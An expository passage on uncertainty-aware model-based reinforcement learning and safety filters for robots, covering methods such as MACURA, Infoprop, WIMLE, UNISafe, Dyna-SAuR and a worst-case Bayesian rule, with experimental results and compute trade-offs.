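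Zymla and colleagues tested a penalty of this kind on a simulated four-legged robot. Without it, the policy earned more reward in the world model but visited more uncertain states. As the penalty weight λ increased, the gap between rewards in the model and in a conventional simulator shrank, partly because the reward in the model fell. A smaller gap therefore means that the model's reward prediction is more accurate, but not necessarily that the policy is better.

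### Shorter rollouts

A planner can also stop using the model before its errors build up. MBPO (2019) trains a policy on short rollouts that start from recorded states, and lengthens them on a fixed schedule during training. Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024), in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, object that such a schedule treats the model as equally accurate everywhere. Their method, MACURA, compares the predictions of each pair of networks in a model ensemble and ends a rollout when the average difference passes a threshold. Rollouts can therefore run longer in familiar states than in unfamiliar ones.

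The MACURA paper also proves a bound on how much the model can overstate a policy's return. The bound resembles the simulation lemma but uses the largest one-step error inside the trusted region instead of the largest error anywhere. The agent can't observe that error, so in practice it has to use disagreement between the models in its ensemble as a proxy. On standard simulated robot tasks, MACURA learned from less data than earlier methods of its type and reached higher scores.

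Infoprop limits the uncertainty of each step, as MACURA does, and also uses the running total described earlier. The total is meant for situations like the corridor, where the networks' predictions differ by a centimetre or less at each step but end up far apart after 100 steps. In their 2026 paper, Frauenknecht and colleagues report that a small robot that balances like a unicycle learned to race using Infoprop and, after 11 minutes of real driving data, clearly outperformed a conventional predictive controller. But Aghabozorgi and colleagues found that Infoprop was not competitive on the much larger problem of making a simulated humanoid run.

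Zymla and colleagues applied the idea to training the world model itself. While training the model on its own multi-step predictions, they ended each rollout once the predictions of its five output heads differed too much. The model was as accurate as one trained on fixed 32-step rollouts, with 72 percent less rollout computation. Over 160 steps, its error was 0.389, compared with 0.429 for the fixed schedule.

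Replaying the same sequence of rollout lengths without looking at the uncertainty gave equally good results. The benefit therefore came from starting with short rollouts and making later ones longer. The uncertainty estimate helped find that schedule, but the experiment gives no evidence that choosing when to stop individual rollouts helped.

Ending a rollout early doesn't make an agent avoid the place where the rollout ended. The planner still has to estimate the reward beyond that point, usually with a value network, and that estimate may be just as wrong as the rest of the rollout would have been. Wang and colleagues also warn that short rollouts can miss delayed hazards. For example, a rollout that ends at the kitchen door won't include a slip on the waxed floor inside.

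### Less weight for uncertain experience

WIMLE, Aghabozorgi and colleagues' method, keeps the uncertain steps but lets the agent learn less from them. Seven models each make several random predictions of the next state and reward, and σ is the standard deviation of all these predictions. The simulated step then gets a weight of

1 / (σ + 1)

in training. A step with σ = 0 counts fully, like real experience, and one with σ = 3 counts a quarter as much.

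The researchers tested WIMLE on 40 simulated control tasks. It solved eight of 14 humanoid tasks, while two strong methods that use no world model solved four and five. On the running task, the agent learned more slowly when every simulated step had a weight of 1, and early in training it could do worse than a version with no world model. With WIMLE's own weights, lengthening rollouts from one step to six helped, and eight steps did no serious harm.

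The σ here mixes both kinds of uncertainty. Aghabozorgi and colleagues defend this with a standard statistical result that assumes observations are unbiased and their errors independent. Under those assumptions, the most precise estimate weights each observation by the inverse of its variance, whatever caused the variance. But a world model's errors are often biased and dependent on each other.

They also prove that positive weights don't change the values the agent is learning towards, only how much each step moves its estimates. They count this as an advantage, since it keeps the weights from distorting a good model's predictions. But it also means that weighting doesn't make the agent cautious. If the agent knows the shortcut only from simulation and the model wrongly values it at 0.9, a weight of one quarter slows the learning, but the agent's estimate still approaches 0.9.

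### Filters that block actions

The methods so far change what the agent learns or prefers. A safety filter instead checks each action before the robot carries it out, and replaces it if necessary. The same filter can work with any policy, even a person steering by remote control.

A safety filter that relies on a world model can inherit the model's mistakes. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car that must stay out of a marked region. The training data never showed the car entering it. When a rollout took the car into the region, the model moved the car to a safe place in the next frame, so the filter learned that driving in was harmless.

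Their filter, UNISafe, treats high uncertainty as a failure in its own right. Each state gets a margin, which is negative if the model recognises a failure such as a toppled block, or if the uncertainty u of the step leading there exceeds a threshold ε. The filter then learns a score for each state:

score = min(margin now, best score reachable at the next step)

The score measures the worst moment on the best path the robot could still take. If the proposed action leads to a state whose score is too low, the filter substitutes the action that keeps the score highest. Rollouts in latent models can return to familiar states, where the networks agree again. Because the score uses the worst moment, one very uncertain step still counts against the action, even if the rest of the rollout looks normal.

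The researchers set ε with conformal prediction, a way of choosing a threshold from held-back data. With 99 held-back runs and a tolerance of 5 percent, a developer would take a high value of u from each run, sort these values from lowest to highest and use the 95th as ε. A new run of the same kind then has at most a 5 percent chance of exceeding ε. This guarantee limits false alarms on familiar runs, but not how often an unfamiliar danger gets a low u.

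In the main simulated test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three and keep the top block on the stack. The table gives results from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Ran out of time | Actions the filter replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and UNISafe's uncertainty | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
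| Known failures and variance of the networks' means | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| Known failures and largest predicted noise | 64% | 25% | 11% | 39% |

The two bottom rows use other measures of uncertainty. One is the largest predicted noise, which MOPO uses and which is aleatoric. The other is the variance of the means, the usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty, though Seo and colleagues call it total uncertainty because it doesn't remove the effect of noise. UNISafe's own measure is a version of the entropy split, so a given disagreement counts for less where the networks expect a lot of noise. The variance of the means gave slightly fewer failures than UNISafe's measure, a difference small enough to be chance, but with it the robot ran out of time in more than a quarter of runs and succeeded less often than with no filter.

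Seo and colleagues also tried UNISafe on a real robot arm playing Jenga, the game of removing blocks from a tower. They replayed 50 recorded sequences of actions that had toppled the tower, and fewer failed with UNISafe than with the filter that ignores uncertainty.

UNISafe needs a fixed set of recordings. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) introduces Dyna-SAuR, which loosens the filter as the robot learns. It trains a filter in rollouts to avoid both failures and uncertain regions, then trains a control policy whose actions pass through that filter in the real environment. The data collected there make the model reliable over a larger region, so the next filter can allow more actions.

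Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested Dyna-SAuR on a pole balanced on a moving cart and on a simulated two-legged walker. It had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than the three methods they compared it with. On the cart task, it had at most one failure in each of its ten training runs, although the goal lay far outside the initial data. But it scored lower on both tasks than an Infoprop agent with no filter. On the walker, its trusted region grew slowly and performance stopped improving. The method also needs some initial data, which somebody has to collect without its protection, and the researchers note that it gives no rigorous guarantee.

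### The worst plausible model

Averaging the five models can hide the one that predicts a 42 percent risk. A more cautious planner would act on the model that predicts the highest risk, as long as that model is still plausible. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) develops this into a proposal for AI systems in general. It describes a committee whose members have different theories of the world, all compatible with the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If that member is in the minority, a vote can approve a harmful action. But the highest risk that any member predicts is never below the true risk, because the correct member's prediction is among them.

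The rule keeps only the plausible theories, because considering every conceivable one would rule out nearly every action. It sorts the theories from most to least probable and keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then rejects the action if the risk exceeds the limit under any remaining theory.

For the robot, the five models start with a probability of 20 percent each. With α = 0.1, the rule keeps all five, so the planner uses the highest risk among them, 42 percent. After two practice stops of 8 m, the average risk is 0.6 percent, and an averaging planner would approve the street. The worst-case rule still keeps the model with a mean of 9.2 m, which gives a risk of 3.6 percent, so a planner using that rule would reject the street. After a third stop of 8 m, the rule drops that model, and the highest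 remaining risk is 0.135 percent.

The chance that the evidence ever pushes the true theory's probability below δ times its starting value is at most δ. So if α is smaller than δ times that starting value, the true theory stays in the set with probability at least 1 − δ, however long the agent keeps learning. For 95 percent confidence, the robot needs α below 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. It would then need seven practice stops instead of three, averaging 8 m.

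All this depends on one of the candidate models being true. None of the five represents a wet road, where the actual risk was 84 percent. The guarantee does not apply there, although repeated practice stops of about 12 m would at least shift the planner towards the most pessimistic model.

Bengio and colleagues tested the rule in a small game. An agent chose among ten actions up to 25 times, and the game exploded if a reward was too high, so the most rewarding actions were also the most dangerous. The true theory was always among the 1,024 candidates. With a small α, the rule rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent died often. At values in between, it did about as well as averaging over the theories, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse, so the game gives little evidence that the rule improves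 on a good average.

The game also shows how quickly small risks add up. An agent that accepts a 10 percent chance of explosion on each action has a 93 percent chance of at least one explosion in 25 actions. A robot that accepted a 1 percent risk of collision at each of 100 independent stops would have a 63 percent chance of at least one collision.

### Dividing the computing budget

Every model in an ensemble takes computing power that could have gone into more rollouts. The earlier error formula gives a way to divide the budget. With N rollouts split evenly among M models, the expected squared error is

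σ²/N + τ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

where σ is the random variation between rollouts, τ the typical error of one model and ρ the correlation between two models' errors. Let one more model cost as much as k rollouts, so that the budget is B = N + kM. At the best division, moving a little of the budget from rollouts to models changes nothing. Setting the derivatives equal gives

rollouts per model = √k × σ / (τ√(1 − ρ))

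For σ = 1 m, τ = 2 m, ρ = 0.5 and k = 100, this gives about seven rollouts per model. The table shows the results for a budget of 1,000.

| Models | Rollouts in all | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 2.00 m |
| 2 | 800 | 1.73 m |
| 5 | 500 | 1.55 m |
| 9 | 100 | 1.49 m |

Most of the gain comes from the first few models, and adding more can't reduce the error below 1.41 m because half the error variance is common to all of them. As ρ approaches 1, the formula allocates all resources to rollouts, since another model would make the same errors. But if the developers split one model's training among nine models, each would probably be worse, and τ would rise.

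The developers train a model once, but the planner runs rollouts at every decision. If training a model takes as much computation as 10 million rollouts and the robot makes a million decisions, each model adds the equivalent of only 10 rollouts per decision. It is then best to run about two rollouts per model at each decision. Memory may limit the number of models before computing time does.

These figures are for estimating an average. Checking a risk limit takes more rollouts. To show with 95 percent confidence that the models' average collision risk is below 1 percent, the planner needs about 300 rollouts without a collision, regardless of how many models produced them.

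Large world models may take too much compute to train several times. Seo and colleagues instead train small networks to predict the next latent state of one finished model. This takes much less compute than training five full models but, like putting several heads on one network, it can't reveal errors in the shared part.

### When caution goes wrong

Refusing an action is safe only if the alternative is safe. In Bengio and colleagues' game, the episode ended if the rule rejected every action. A robot already moving at speed has no such option, so its planner has to compare the risks of every available action, including braking. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem and suggest having a human mentor show the agent which actions do no harm.

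An agent that always avoids what it doesn't know collects no data about it, so its uncertainty never falls. The usual solution is to treat real and imagined experience differently. *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) rewards the agent for exploring the environment where small predictors disagree, and uses the same disagreement to discard unreliable rollouts when training the policy. Its agent outperformed earlier methods on driving, control, video-game and maze tasks. This works well in a simulator, where a crash does no harm, but a robot on a street needs somewhere safe to explore, or a filter that expands gradually, like Dyna-SAuR's.

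A harder objection is that every method here depends on the uncertainty estimate. When Seo and colleagues raised UNISafe's threshold by 0.3 in the car task, the share of unsafe states the filter recognised fell from 95 to 43 percent. Even a well-chosen threshold can't help if the networks agree on a wrong prediction. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the model can be wrong even about familiar situations, and that their separate ensemble may not reflect the model's uncertainty. A planner that searches thousands of plans for one below the risk limit will also tend to find plans whose risk the models underestimate.

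Some researchers avoid explicit uncertainty estimates for this reason. COMBO, for example, makes its value estimates conservative instead. According to Wang and colleagues, the COMBO paper gave evidence that uncertainty estimates can be unreliable. But when Seo and colleagues adapted the method as a filter for the block task, the robot failed in 41 percent of runs, the same as with no filter. COMBO was designed for a different purpose, so this is weak evidence against the method itself, but it does suggest that general pessimism is a poor substitute for knowing which actions are dangerous.

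Wang and colleagues point out that a filter can at least avoid repeating the planner's mistakes by using different evidence. For the delivery robot, a separate sensor that measures grip would help more than a sixth network trained on the same logs.

Wang and colleagues also caution that better task scores don't by themselves show physical safety. MOPO and MOReL showed that pessimism can improve an agent's reward on simulated tasks, and WIMLE's results are of the same kind. The filter studies provide better evidence because they counted failures directly, but they did so mostly in simulation, and UNISafe's arm still failed in one run out of five. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting reward along with the rate of safety violations and the share of plans the system rejected or shortened. For a physical robot, they also recommend reporting the time it takes to intervene, because a correct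 warning doesn't help if the robot can no longer stop.
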